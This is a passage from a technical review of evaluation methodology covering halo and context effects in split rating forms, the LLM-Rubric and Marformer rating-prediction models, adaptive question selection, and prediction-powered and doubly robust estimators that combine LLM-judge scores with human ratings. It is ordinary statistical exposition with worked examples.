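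Scoring each attribute in a separate request did not reliably lower the average CorrGap. Switching from separate to joint scoring changed it from 0.183 to 0.189 for one model, from 0.161 to 0.152 for another, and from 0.164 to 0.205 for a third. Telling the judge to ignore the other attributes barely helped. Li and Chaturvedi had more success with DimCheck, in which a model deletes the irrelevant parts of the judge's written reasoning before the judge gives its score. This lowered the average CorrGap by about 0.02 for all three models without making their scores much less accurate.

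CorrGap treats the human scores as correct, although they may contain halo effects too. Li and Chaturvedi found that human raters agreed about equally well in both groups of texts, and concluded that halo had probably not affected the human scores much. This check can detect halo that comes from raters' differing impressions, but if all the raters like a fluent summary and give it extra credit for relevance, they will still agree.

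Some evidence suggests that people are more prone to halo than LLM judges. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the two on student essays, measuring halo as the correlation that remained between attribute scores after a statistical model had removed the expected correlation. On one set of essays, the median was 0.19 for the LLM judges, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another, it was 0.37 against 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same study had found more halo in the LLM judges, because the statistical model was fitted to people and LLM judges separately. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on how halo is measured.

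### Random forms balance context only on average

In the example with twelve attributes, accuracy appears on Form 1 with the block that contains tone, and on Form 2 with the block about harm. Suppose the same replies would average 3.8 for accuracy on Form 1, 3.5 on Form 2 and 3.4 on the full form. Random assignment gives both short forms similar replies, so the pooled average will be close to 3.65. But this average mixes two contexts, and collecting more data will not move it towards 3.4.

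Standard methods for missing data assume that a score does not depend on the rest of the form. For accuracy, this means that

Y_accuracy(Form 1) = Y_accuracy(Form 2) = Y_accuracy(full form)

apart from random error, where Y_accuracy(form) is the score a rater would give on that form. Random assignment does not make this true, but it does make part of it testable, because a difference between the averages on Forms 1 and 2 can come only from the forms or from chance. NAEP could not make this check in 1986, when a new form and a new group of pupils arrived together.

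If a split form and a full form give different scores, the split form may be the better one. Raters may score accuracy most carefully when it is the only attribute shown, and the experiments above often found higher agreement with fewer attributes.

Comparisons between systems can remain valid despite context effects. If every system's replies go to all the forms in equal proportions, and one form raises every system's accuracy score by 0.3, the differences between systems stay the same. But the differences can change if the effect depends on the reply. A system that writes charming but unreliable replies might gain more than its competitors when raters score tone and accuracy together.

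Scores for single outputs are less robust. If a developer withholds every reply that scores below 3 for accuracy, some replies near the threshold will pass or fail because of the form they got. Using every form for each reply would solve this, but it requires more raters per reply.

In the experiment by Novikova and colleagues, quality was the attribute whose meaning seemed to change most when workers judged it alongside others. Many analyses use a question about overall quality or preference, so it is commonly recommended for the common block, but its meaning may differ between forms. If raters on Form 1 take "overall quality" to mean style and raters on Form 2 take it to mean safety, the question no longer links the forms as intended. Asking it first would give every rater the same context for it, but the answer could then influence the other scores.

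### Imputing from inflated correlations

Halo is a particular problem for imputation, which uses correlations between attributes to fill in missing scores. Researchers can directly measure how one rater's accuracy and tone scores are related only on forms that contain both attributes, and halo can inflate the relationship on those forms.

As an invented example, suppose that the true accuracy and tone of replies each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. Each rater also forms an impression of the reply, with a variance of 0.5, and adds it to both scores. The correlation between the scores is then

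(0.2 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.47

If a reply has no accuracy score and its tone score is 2 points above average, the imputation model predicts an accuracy score 2 × 0.47 = 0.93 points above average. But the best estimate of the reply's true accuracy is only 2 × 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.27 points above average. The model predicts well the score the rater would have given, but that score includes the rater's halo. This error makes a pleasant reply that contains a dangerous mistake look more accurate than it is.

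The average accuracy score stays correct in this example because the impressions average out to zero, but halo makes it less precise by raising the variance of each score from 1 to 1.5. Halo also raises the correlation between accuracy and tone scores from 0.2 to 0.47. With 600 accuracy scores and 900 tone scores, the formula for split questionnaires then gives an effective sample size of 647 instead of 608. This makes the design appear more efficient, but the increase is too small to offset the higher variance.

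A developer can reduce the problem by having different raters score the two attributes of the same reply and correcting the correlation for disagreement between raters. However, an impression that all raters share, such as a preference for long replies, will still inflate the correlation.

Context effects can also weaken correlations. On the Likert scale, informativeness and quality were clearly related in the separate tasks but unrelated in the joint one. A model trained on the joint task would not have learned to use informativeness to predict quality.

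### Fixing, rotating and modelling the context

Developers can respond to context effects by keeping the context constant, varying it so that its effects average out, or estimating its effects and subtracting them.

Fixed blocks keep part of the context constant. If accuracy, tone and privacy always appear together, in the same order and on their own screen, accuracy is always shown with the same two attributes. The rest of the form still varies, but it may matter less because it is on a different screen. In the experiment by Kern and colleagues, for example, offensive-language labels were almost equally common whether they came on the first or second screen for a tweet. Fixed blocks also help developers track changes over time. Halo can still occur within a block, and it will keep affecting the same attributes, so attributes that raters easily confuse are better off in different blocks.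 This agrees with the earlier advice to separate closely related attributes for precision.

Rotating the order of the attributes spreads order and fatigue effects evenly across them, as it does for blocks of test questions. Kern and colleagues recommend some variation in task structure during data collection, especially for test sets. But rotation does not remove halo. Ito and Kashima shuffled the attributes in their joint task, and the scores were still much closer together than in the separate tasks. Changing the order for every output could also slow raters down, so giving each rater one fixed random order may be more practical. The software should record the order either way.

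The analyst can also add form effects to the statistical model. In a simple version, the score that rater j gives output i for attribute k on form f is

Y = quality_ik + severity_j + context_kf + error

where the last term before the error is the amount by which form f raises or lowers scores for attribute k. With random assignment, the analyst can estimate the differences between forms from their averages. The estimates need a lot of data, however. With 900 outputs, one rating each and three forms, accuracy receives 300 scores on each of two forms. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations. The gap between the highest and lowest hate-speech rates in the experiment by Kern and colleagues was about 0.15 standard deviations, so such a project would have less than an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80% chance would take more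 than 700 outputs on each of the two forms, or more still if each rater's scores resemble each other.

Adding a constant for each form corrects the averages but not the inflated correlations. For those, Ito and Kashima replaced the rater's general severity with an impression of the particular text:

Y = impression_ij + (quality of attribute k relative to the whole text)_ik + constant_k + error

A worker's impression of a text varies around the text's overall quality plus the worker's usual generosity. If one worker scores a text higher than expected on every attribute, the model treats most of the excess as part of that impression and not as evidence about each attribute. Ito and Kashima estimated the texts' quality from the joint scores of five to ten workers, then compared the estimates with the average of 100 separate scores. For the reviews, adding the impression term improved the estimates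 of overall quality for every number of workers. With five workers, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.41. For the profiles, adding the term made the estimates slightly or moderately worse in four of six cases.

*Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) uses an extension of the many-facet Rasch model to try to separate illusory from true halo. Such models depend on assumptions about what halo looks like, and an impression shared by every rater is hard to distinguish from real quality. A developer can test these assumptions by collecting separate scores for each attribute on a random sample of outputs, alongside a sample scored with the full form. If accuracy and tone are much less correlated in the separate scores, even after correcting for disagreement between raters, the developer should not use the full-form correlation to fill in missing scores.

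For LLM judges, scoring each attribute in a separate request is an inexpensive precaution. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that judging one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost by much less. The paper's main conclusions about cheaper alternatives to LLM judges did not change when the LLM judges were given whole rubrics instead. Human raters have to reread the output for each separate task, so a developer can usually afford single-attribute scores only for a small sample.

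## LLM-Rubric and Marformer: predicting the ratings nobody gave

LLM-Rubric and Marformer predict how a particular rater would have scored a given output on a given attribute. They can use other ratings of the same output, from people or from an LLM judge. A reward model like ArmoRM instead predicts every score from the text alone, even if a rater has already scored half of the attributes.

### The conversations and their raters

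*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of conversations in which an AI assistant answers questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The form covers nine attributes: naturalness, four about sources and citations, redundancy, conciseness, the number of exchanges, and overall satisfaction. All but one use a scale from 1 to 4.

The ratings come from two sets of conversations. In the first set of 250, a language model played the user, and three of 24 professional annotators rated each conversation. In the second set of 223, 13 of the same annotators talked to the assistant and rated their own conversations. Annotators answered every question that applied, so the gaps come from annotators who didn't rate a conversation at all. Each conversation in the first set has no ratings from 21 of the 24.

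### Calibrating an LLM judge to each rater

LLM-Rubric predicts a rater's scores in three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the conversation and answers the nine questions in separate requests. For each question it gives a probability for every possible score.
2. A small neural network takes all of these probabilities and converts them into probabilities for one rater's scores. Each of its weights is the sum of a part that all raters share and a part that belongs to that rater.
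3. Training adjusts the weights to make the scores that raters really gave more probable. It covers all nine attributes at first, then only overall satisfaction.

The shared weights let the network learn from every rater. The personal weights can capture, for example, that one rater hardly ever gives a 4 or cares more than the others about citations. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 to scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, its prediction is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities, 2.8.

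After training the network on the simulated conversations, Hashemi and colleagues tested it on the 223 real ones:

| How the method predicts overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation with real scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same average for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's own answer | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5's answer to that question, calibrated to the rater | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5's answers to all nine questions, calibrated to the rater | 0.42 | 0.35 |

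Hashemi and colleagues conclude from the errors that the full system explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction, but the correlation is too low for that. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so predictions with a correlation of 0.35 must have a typical error of at least 0.8 × √(1 − 0.35²) = 0.75. The correlation may be an average over raters, but as published, the errors and the correlation can't describe the same set of predictions. The full system does best on both measures, so asking the LLM judge about specific attributes probably helped. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current LLM judge would do.

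Human scores on the other attributes also improved the predictions of overall satisfaction. Leaving out the first stage of training, which uses all nine attributes, lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.23. ArmoRM fits separate regressions, so it cannot use the other attributes in this way.

A further test is more relevant to split forms, because the network also saw human scores on the other eight attributes of the same conversation. These results are for the simulated conversations, where several people had rated each one:

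| What the network sees | Personal weights | Correlation with the rater's satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge's answers | yes | 0.40 |
| LLM judge's answers and other raters' scores | no | 0.36 |
| LLM judge's answers and the same rater's scores | no | 0.48 |
| LLM judge's answers and the same rater's scores | yes | 0.61 |

The rater's own scores were more useful than the other raters' scores. Part of the reason may be halo, in which case the network is partly predicting the rater's general impression. On the real conversations, the last method in the table reached a correlation of 0.72 with the LLM judge's answers included and 0.63 without them.

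In this test, the network predicted a missing rating from the same rater's other ratings, as a split design would require. But the missing rating was always overall satisfaction, which probably depends on the other attributes more than, say, accuracy depends on tone. The network also received all eight other scores and was trained on complete forms.

### How Marformer learns from incomplete ratings

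Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, present a more general method, which can use any available ratings to predict any others. It borrows its training procedure from BERT, which learned language by filling in words that its developers had hidden:

1. The software lists every rating as a combination of output, rater and attribute. Each has either a score or a blank.
2. It hides a random 15% of the scores that raters gave.
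3. The network passes information between ratings that share an output, a rater or an attribute. A hidden accuracy score can therefore draw on the same rater's tone score, another rater's accuracy score for the same reply, and how the rater usually scores accuracy.
4. For each hidden rating, the network gives a probability for every possible score.
5. Training adjusts the network to make the hidden scores more probable. The software then hides a different 15% and repeats the process many times.
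6. After training, the network receives all the available scores and predicts the ones that nobody gave.

An LLM judge counts as another rater, and its answers can be entered as probabilities. Marformer predicts each missing rating separately. To fill in several ratings consistently with one another, as multiple imputation requires, the software can draw one rating from its predicted distribution, add it to the input and then predict the next.

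### Why the gaps have to be completely random

Marformer is trained on the observed ratings and then predicts the missing ones. This works if observed and missing ratings differ only by chance, so Singh and colleagues justify the method only for data that are missing completely at random.

A weaker condition can mislead the network. As in the earlier example, suppose the software asks about harm for every reply with a risk mark but for only one in ten of the others. The table shows 1,000 replies, with probabilities from an example by Singh and colleagues:

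| | Not harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Not risky, all replies | 400 | 100 |
| Not risky, replies with a harm score | 40 | 10 |
| Risky, all replies | 100 | 400 |
| Risky, replies with a harm score | 100 | 400 |

The harm scores are missing at random, because whether a reply has one depends only on its risk mark. A network that learns to predict harm from the risk mark correctly estimates that 20% of replies without the mark are harmful, since 10 of the 50 with harm scores are. But the same training also teaches it to predict the risk mark from the harm score. Of the 140 harmless replies with a harm score, 100 have a risk mark, so it learns that a harmless reply has a 71% chance of being marked. The true figure among all 500 harmless replies is 20%. The network would make this error on any reply that has a harm score but was never checked for risk.

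The bias may often be small. Singh and colleagues ran exploratory tests on two kinds of artificial data in which the gaps depended on observed values, and got broadly similar results. They plan a different training method for such data, which fills the gaps before hiding any values.

Assigning forms at random satisfies the condition, as long as raters don't skip questions and their scores don't depend on the rest of the form. But random assignment doesn't guarantee enough information. If no rater scores both accuracy and tone on the same reply, the network will still predict one from the other, as ordinary imputation software does, but the prediction will depend on how the network generalises. Singh and colleagues would like predictions in such cases to have high uncertainty, but the current method doesn't ensure this.

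### The test on real ratings

For a test on real ratings, Singh and colleagues used 225 of the LLM-Rubric conversations. They describe these as conversations between humans and AI, but most had three raters each, so they must come from the set with simulated users. The human raters' scores fill about 12.5% of the table. GPT-4o-mini, a newer LLM judge, supplied probabilities for all nine attributes of every conversation.

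The researchers trained the network on up to 175 conversations, used 25 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the last 25. They hid all 666 human ratings of the test conversations and left only the LLM judge's answers visible. The network then had to predict how each rater had scored each conversation.

The main measure is log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the method gave to the true score. Lower is better, and giving each of the four scores a probability of 25% produces 1.39. The table compares Marformer with two of the baselines. One is a Bayesian model that treats each rater as a mixture of a few typical raters. The other ignores the conversation and predicts from how often the rater gave each score on that attribute in the past:

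| Training conversations | Marformer | Bayesian model | Rater's past scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 1.12 | 1.20 | not given |
| 175 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

With ten training conversations, Marformer did much worse than uniform guessing because it was often confident and wrong. With 175, it beat all the baselines, which also included two neural imputation methods and two simpler statistical models. It trained in about 22 minutes, compared with 162 minutes for the Bayesian model.

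The improvement in log-loss is modest. A log-loss of 1.01 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% for the true score, compared with 33% for the baseline that uses no information about the conversation. Squared error improved more, with 0.59 for Marformer and 0.78 for the Bayesian model, but Marformer's typical error was still about 0.77 points on a four-point scale. With only 25 test conversations, some of the difference between methods could be chance.

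Marformer's probabilities were well calibrated after training on 175 conversations, meaning scores given a probability of, say, 30% occurred about 30% of the time. With ten training conversations, they were less well calibrated than the Bayesian model's. A small project should therefore test a simple baseline before relying on a large network.

The paper doesn't compare Marformer with LLM-Rubric's own network. On an earlier project page, Singh, Shi and colleagues report that Marformer did significantly better on these data, but they give no figures.

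### Whether the tests cover a split form

Marformer's test on real data hides every human rating of a conversation, but a rater with a split form skips only some attributes. LLM-Rubric's results with the rater's own scores suggest that the attributes they do score help predict the rest. Marformer might therefore do better on a split form than on this test, but Singh and colleagues did not try a split form on real ratings.

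The researchers did hide scattered ratings in a test with artificial raters. The test had 639 ratings, from 71 pairs of rater and output with nine attributes each. The software hid 316 and left 323 visible, so raters kept about half of their scores on average. After training on data from 4,000 outputs, Marformer reached a log-loss of 0.68. A Bayesian model that had the correct formula for generating the ratings reached 0.60.

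This resembles a split form with randomly chosen attributes. But the artificial raters' scores had no halo effect, because the formula has no term for a rater's personal impression of an output. They also could not depend on which other attributes were on the form. The test shows that Marformer can predict ratings missing in this way when its assumptions hold.

Fixed blocks make the missing scores harder to predict. In the example with twelve attributes, a rater with Form 1 scores blocks A and B, and the network has to predict all of block C. Training hides only 15% of the scores, though, so when the network is trained to predict a harm score from another form, it usually has the other block C scores as input. Predicting the whole block without them is harder. Hiding whole blocks during training would help, and Singh and colleagues note that Marformer allows such patterns. No form contains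 all three blocks, however, so the network would still have to infer how A and B jointly predict C from examples that each contain only two blocks. Giving some raters the full form would provide direct examples.

Researchers could test this with the existing LLM-Rubric ratings by hiding three of the nine scores on every form, training one network on the remaining six and another on the complete forms, and comparing their predictions on new conversations. This would measure how much accuracy drops when scores are missing. It would not measure context effects, because the raters had all filled in the full form.

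### Which attribute to ask about next

Predicted probabilities can also help a developer decide what to ask. Suppose the developer has to publish or withhold a medical reply, and the predicted probability that it is harmful, given the ratings so far, is 20%. Publishing a harmful reply costs $100 and withholding a harmless one costs $10. The expected loss is 0.2 × $100 = $20 for publishing and 0.8 × $10 = $8 for withholding, so without more information the developer should withhold the reply.

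The value of information is the amount by which another answer would reduce the expected loss:

VOI = (expected loss of the best decision now) − (average expected loss of the best decision after the answer)

Suppose there is a 70% chance that a rater would find the reply accurate. The chance of harm would fall to 5% after a good accuracy score and rise to 55% after a poor one. The developer would publish after a good score, with an expected loss of $5, and withhold after a poor one, with an expected loss of $4.50. The average expected loss is 0.7 × $5 + 0.3 × $4.50 = $4.85, compared with $8 without the score, so the score is worth $8 − $4.85 = $3.15.

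Now suppose there is a 60% chance that a rater would find the reply clear, and that the chance of harm would be 15% for a clear reply and 27.5% for an unclear one. The developer would withhold the reply in both cases, so the clarity score is worth nothing, even though it is related to harm. A specialist's verdict on harm, if it were always right, would remove the whole $8 loss:

| Next attribute | Value | Cost | Net gain |
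|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | $0 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Accuracy | $3.15 | $2 | $1.15 |
| Harm | $8 | $6 | $2 |

Asking the specialist about harm has the largest net gain. Singh and colleagues mention another rule, which picks the question with the highest net gain per dollar. Under that rule, the developer would ask about accuracy first, because it scores 0.58 against 0.33 for harm. The harm verdict would then be worth at most $5, less than its cost of $6, so the developer would stop. The total expected cost would be $6.85, compared with $6 for going straight to the specialist. The rule is better suited to a developer with a fixed budget for many replies.

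Both rules calculate the value of only the next question. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012), which uses a similar calculation to choose products for a user to rate, warns that this shortcut can fail. Two scores might change the decision together even if neither would alone, and a rule that values each separately would select neither.

The calculation also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. If the model put the chance of harm at 2% when it was really 20%, the developer would calculate an expected loss from publishing of $2 instead of $20, and would not pay $6 for a specialist. Marformer's performance with ten training conversations suggests that a new project should not start with adaptive questions.

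Human raters can answer an extra question faster while they still have the reply open. If reading the reply takes four minutes and each score takes half a minute, one more score takes the current rater half a minute but would take a new rater four and a half. The software should therefore choose follow-up questions immediately. Hashemi et al. and Singh et al. both propose adaptive questions, but neither group tested them with raters.

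### Adaptive questions and random forms

An adaptive plan suits decisions about individual replies, because it directs specialists' time to the ones where the decision is still uncertain. A fixed random plan spends some of that time on obvious cases, but it gives every reply the same chance of receiving each question, so simple averages of the ratings are unbiased. It also produces the kind of missing ratings that Marformer's training requires.

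The ratings that an adaptive plan leaves out are still missing at random if the software chooses questions using only recorded information, because its choices then cannot depend on scores that nobody has given. The same is true of the adaptive surveys by Zhang and colleagues.

This stops being true if an unrecorded impression influences the choice. A rater might notice something alarming in a reply and decide to score harm, without giving any other score that reflects the worry. The harm scores would then be missing not at random. Scores can also be missing not at random if the developer deletes the earlier scores that the software used to make the choice. Ratings that people volunteer are especially suspect. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) found evidence, in both the ratings and a user survey, that song ratings from the LaunchCast music service were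 not missing at random.

Even when the data are missing at random, an adaptive rule can leave whole groups of outputs with no rating on an attribute. If the software in the medical example asked about harm only after a poor accuracy score, 55% of the replies with a harm score would be harmful, compared with 20% of all replies. The analyst could not correct this by weighting, because no accurate reply would have a harm score. A correction would be possible if the software also asked about harm for a random tenth of the accurate replies.

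Adaptive plans also create a problem for retraining. If a developer uses Marformer to choose questions, the uncollected ratings will be missing at random but not missing completely at random, and the simple training method can learn false relationships from the resulting data. *Order-Agnostic Autoregressive Modelling with Missing Data* (Peis, Olmos and Frellsen, 2026) describes a related network that can learn from data with more general kinds of gaps and choose which missing value to collect next. It consistently outperformed established imputation methods on a range of real datasets. A simpler precaution is to assign a random form to a fixed share of outputs, and train and test Marformer only on those outputs.

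## Machine ratings for every output, human ratings for a sample

LLM-Rubric and Marformer predict single ratings, and an average of their predictions includes their errors. A project that only needs averages can use a simpler method that corrects those errors. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes that an LLM judge first score every output and people then score a random sample. The final analysis uses the human scores to measure the LLM's error and correct for it, whereas evaluators often use human scores only to check that the LLM agrees with people and then rely on the LLM alone.

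### Correcting the machine's average

In its simplest form, the estimate is

average LLM score for all outputs + average of (human score − LLM score) in the sample

Suppose an LLM judge scores 2,000 replies for accuracy and gives them an average of 4.10. People score a random 200 of these replies and give an average of 3.70, while the LLM's average for the same 200 is 4.15. The LLM's scores are 0.45 points too high on average, so the estimated human average for all 2,000 replies is 4.10 − 0.45 = 3.65. This is slightly lower than 3.70 because the sample, by chance, had a higher average LLM score than the full set.

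This is the adjusted average from split questionnaires with a slope of 1, since 3.70 + 1 × (4.10 − 4.15) is also 3.65. The LLM's score replaces the question that everybody answers. Statisticians call a measurement that is available for every output an auxiliary variable.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the LLM is, because the average gap in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the LLM's average error. Its precision depends on the LLM. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 1, LLM scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, and their correlation is 0.7. The standard error is then 0.053, compared with 0.071 for the human average alone, so the 200 human scores combined with the LLM scores are about as precise as 350 human scores alone. If the LLM's scores were unrelated to people's, the standard error would rise to 0.089, and the project would do better to use the human average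 alone.

### What "doubly robust" means

Kim's full estimator also works when some outputs are more likely than others to go to a person. It is the average, over all outputs, of

prediction + (R/π) × (human score − prediction)

where R is 1 if a person scored the output and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that a person would score it. As in the earlier example of risky replies, a gap with a one-in-ten chance of being observed counts ten times.

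The estimator is doubly robust, which means that in large samples it gives the right average if either the predictions or the probabilities come from a correct model. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, show this in a simulation with 10,000 observations and a true average of 5. The table gives the mean squared error of three estimators:

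| | Predictions only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Prediction model wrong | 2.04 | 0.056 | 0.057 |
| Probability model wrong | 0.056 | 2.70 | 0.056 |
| Both models wrong | 2.06 | 2.69 | 2.58 |

In a planned design the developer chooses the probability that a rater is asked for each score, so a poor prediction model cannot bias the average. If raters skip some attributes, however, the real chance of getting a score is unknown and this protection no longer holds. The method corrects the LLM's scores towards those people give on the form they saw, including any context effects. The LLM's prompt has to stay the same throughout, since LLM judges are sensitive to how a task is set up.

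### Relying on the LLM only as far as it helps

Statisticians know the simple estimate as prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the LLM's contribution by a weight λ between 0 and 1:

human average + λ × (LLM average for all outputs − LLM average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average. The best λ is roughly the slope from a regression of human scores on LLM scores, which is 0.875 in the example with a correlation of 0.7. If the LLM's scores are unrelated to people's, the best λ is 0, and the LLM's scores don't make the estimate worse.

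The weight λ matters in practice. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) used data in which GPT-4o answered 68 survey questions on behalf of real respondents, based on a profile of each person. Ordinary PPI failed to reduce the variance for 58 of the questions, and on average its variance was about 12% larger than with human answers alone. The best λ was zero for 26 questions.

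These results were poor even though GPT-4o's answers agreed with people's fairly well, at 76% on a measure where people agreed with their own earlier answers 82% of the time. The correction benefits from an LLM whose scores track differences between cases, even if those scores are inaccurate. For example, if an LLM scores every reply exactly one point too high, a few human scores are enough to determine the error exactly. An LLM that gives every reply the average human score gets the average right but provides no information about which replies are better.

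### How many human ratings a project needs

Kim starts from the number of human ratings, n*, that a project would need without an LLM. If the LLM scores N outputs and people score n of them, the precision is the same when

1/n* = (1 − R²)/n + R²/N

where R² is the share of the variance in human scores that the LLM's scores predict. This is again the split-questionnaire formula. It assumes that the analyst first calibrates the LLM's scores to the human ones, as PPI++ does with λ. For a target of 200, it gives these numbers of human ratings:

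| R² | LLM scores 400 outputs | LLM scores 2,000 outputs | Unlimited LLM scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 190 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |

However many outputs the LLM scores, people still have to provide at least n(1 − R²) ratings. LLM-Rubric's correlation of 0.35 with overall satisfaction corresponds to an R² of 0.12, so its scores would save at most 12% of the human ratings.

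The main risk is assuming too high an R². A developer who expects 0.7 would plan 65 human ratings alongside 2,000 LLM scores to match the precision of 200 human ratings. If the true value is 0.5, the result is only as precise as 126 human ratings. Kim recommends planning with a conservatively low R² or checking a range of values. The formula also treats one person's rating as the standard, so where raters disagree a lot, R² will be low even for an LLM that predicts the average rater well.

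Comparing two systems requires a different correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply PPI to translation systems that process the same texts. With plenty of automatic scores, the share of human ratings saved is about

(correlation between the human and automatic score differences)²

where each difference is one system's score minus the other's on the same text. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves about a quarter of the human ratings. A judge that can tell hard questions from easy ones, but not which of two replies is better, saves nothing in such a comparison. Its correlation with human scores across all replies could still be high, so developers should calculate R² from the differences if they plan to compare systems.

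### Messages from the same conversation

These formulas assume that the outputs are independent, but messages in one conversation usually are not, because they share a user, a topic and often a misunderstanding. If a chatbot misreads a user's first question about a software bug, all eight of its replies in that conversation may be bad for the same reason. Those eight low scores provide less evidence about the chatbot than eight low scores from separate conversations.

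If each conversation provides m ratings and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent ratings. With eight ratings per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7, so 200 ratings from 25 conversations give the same precision as about 118 independent ratings.

Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when an analyst ignores this. They used OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset of 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversations, with human scores for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid some of the scores, with a probability that depended on the message's content, and then tried to estimate the average of the full set. The plain average of the remaining scores was biased, and its confidence intervals did not contain the true average. The doubly robust estimates were closer, but when they treated messages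 as independent, the interval for humour still missed the true average. A cluster-robust interval, computed by adding up the corrected scores within each conversation and measuring how much the totals vary, contained it.

A single miss is weak evidence, because even a correct 95% interval misses the true average one time in twenty. A simulation that repeated the analysis 500 times for each of several group sizes, up to 100 observations per group, gives better evidence. Intervals that ignored the groups contained the true average less than 95% of the time, while the cluster-robust intervals reached 95%.

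In a second test on the real conversations, whether a score was missing also depended on the earlier messages. Intervals that allowed for dependence were at least 10% wider than those that did not. If the true standard error is 10% larger than the reported one, an interval labelled 95% contains the true value about 92.5% of the time. If it is 50% larger, coverage falls to about 81%.

A developer can limit the problem by spreading human ratings over many conversations, though this takes more reading time. Raters create dependence too. The cluster-robust method assumes that different conversations are independent, but a harsh rater who scores messages from fifty conversations lowers the scores in all of them. Either the analysis has to allow for both kinds of dependence, or the design has to spread the rating work so widely that no single rater has much effect on the results.

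### Dividing human ratings among attributes

An LLM judge may predict human ratings of clarity well but ratings of harm poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Collecting the same number of human ratings for every dimension would be wasteful.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan, whose paper first appeared in April 2026, work out how to divide a fixed budget. They define a question's rectification difficulty, A, as the variance that remains in people's answers after PPI++ has made the best use of the LLM. With n human answers, the squared standard error is then A/n. To minimise the total squared error, the number of human answers to question k should be proportional to

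√(w_k × A_k / c_k)

where w is the question's importance and c is the cost of an answer. An attribute that is four times as difficult as another should therefore receive twice as many human ratings, if the two are equally important and cost the same.

The difficulty of a new question is unknown before anyone has answered it. Ye and Yoganarasimhan train a model on past surveys to predict it from the question's wording and answer options. They tested this by drawing small samples from two large surveys, with questions that the model had not seen. The table shows the reduction in mean squared error compared with asking every question equally often and ignoring the LLM:

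| | Behavioural economics, 68 questions | US politics, 133 questions |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++, equal numbers of answers | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| PPI++, numbers based on predicted difficulty | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| PPI++, numbers based on true difficulty | 14.5% | 17.1% |

They say the middle row is equivalent to needing roughly 11% and 10% fewer human answers. Their direct calculation of the budget saved gives 9.0% and 11.5%, and the difference is partly due to rounding in small samples.

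Most of the gain comes from dividing the answers among questions better, and probably little of it depends on the LLM. In the economics survey, the average variance of human answers was 0.110 and the average difficulty was 0.106, so the rule mostly assigns more people to the questions on which they differ most. A designer could do much of this using only the variance of human answers in past surveys, although Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method still beats an allocation based on human variance.

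They also tried estimating difficulty from a pilot instead of using predictions. With 2,000 answers for 68 questions, a pilot of ten answers per question made the final error 4.6% larger than under equal division, because ten answers give a poor estimate of difficulty. A pilot of 20 per question reduced the error by 8.7% but used two thirds of the budget. For a project with twelve attributes, 20 pilot ratings per attribute would use only 12% of a budget of 2,000.

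### Blocks of attributes

In a split questionnaire, people answer whole blocks of questions, so the designer decides how many people receive each block. Ye and Yoganarasimhan extend their rule to this case by replacing the difficulty of a question with the difficulty of a block. If the goal is a precise average for each question, a block's difficulty is the weighted sum of its questions' difficulties. If the analyst will combine questions into a total score, the calculation must also include the correlations between one person's answers.

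The same rule can divide ratings among blocks of attributes. As an invented example, take the three blocks of four attributes from the start, and suppose that human scores on every attribute have a variance of 1. The developer can afford 880 block ratings, each of which is one rater scoring one block for one reply:

| Block | Variance the LLM predicts | Difficulty | Square root | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
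| A: accuracy, completeness, reasoning, relevance | 36% | 4 × 0.64 = 2.56 | 1.6 | 320 |
| B: clarity, tone, length, format | 75% | 4 × 0.25 = 1.00 | 1.0 | 200 |
| C: likelihood of harm, severity of harm, bias, privacy | 19% | 4 × 0.81 = 3.24 | 1.8 | 360 |

The total squared error is only 5% lower than with 293 ratings for each block, even though the LLM is much better at predicting one block than another. Kim calculated similar savings for an average over two groups of outputs. Uneven sampling saved up to 12.9% of human ratings when the LLM had an R² of 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and about 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

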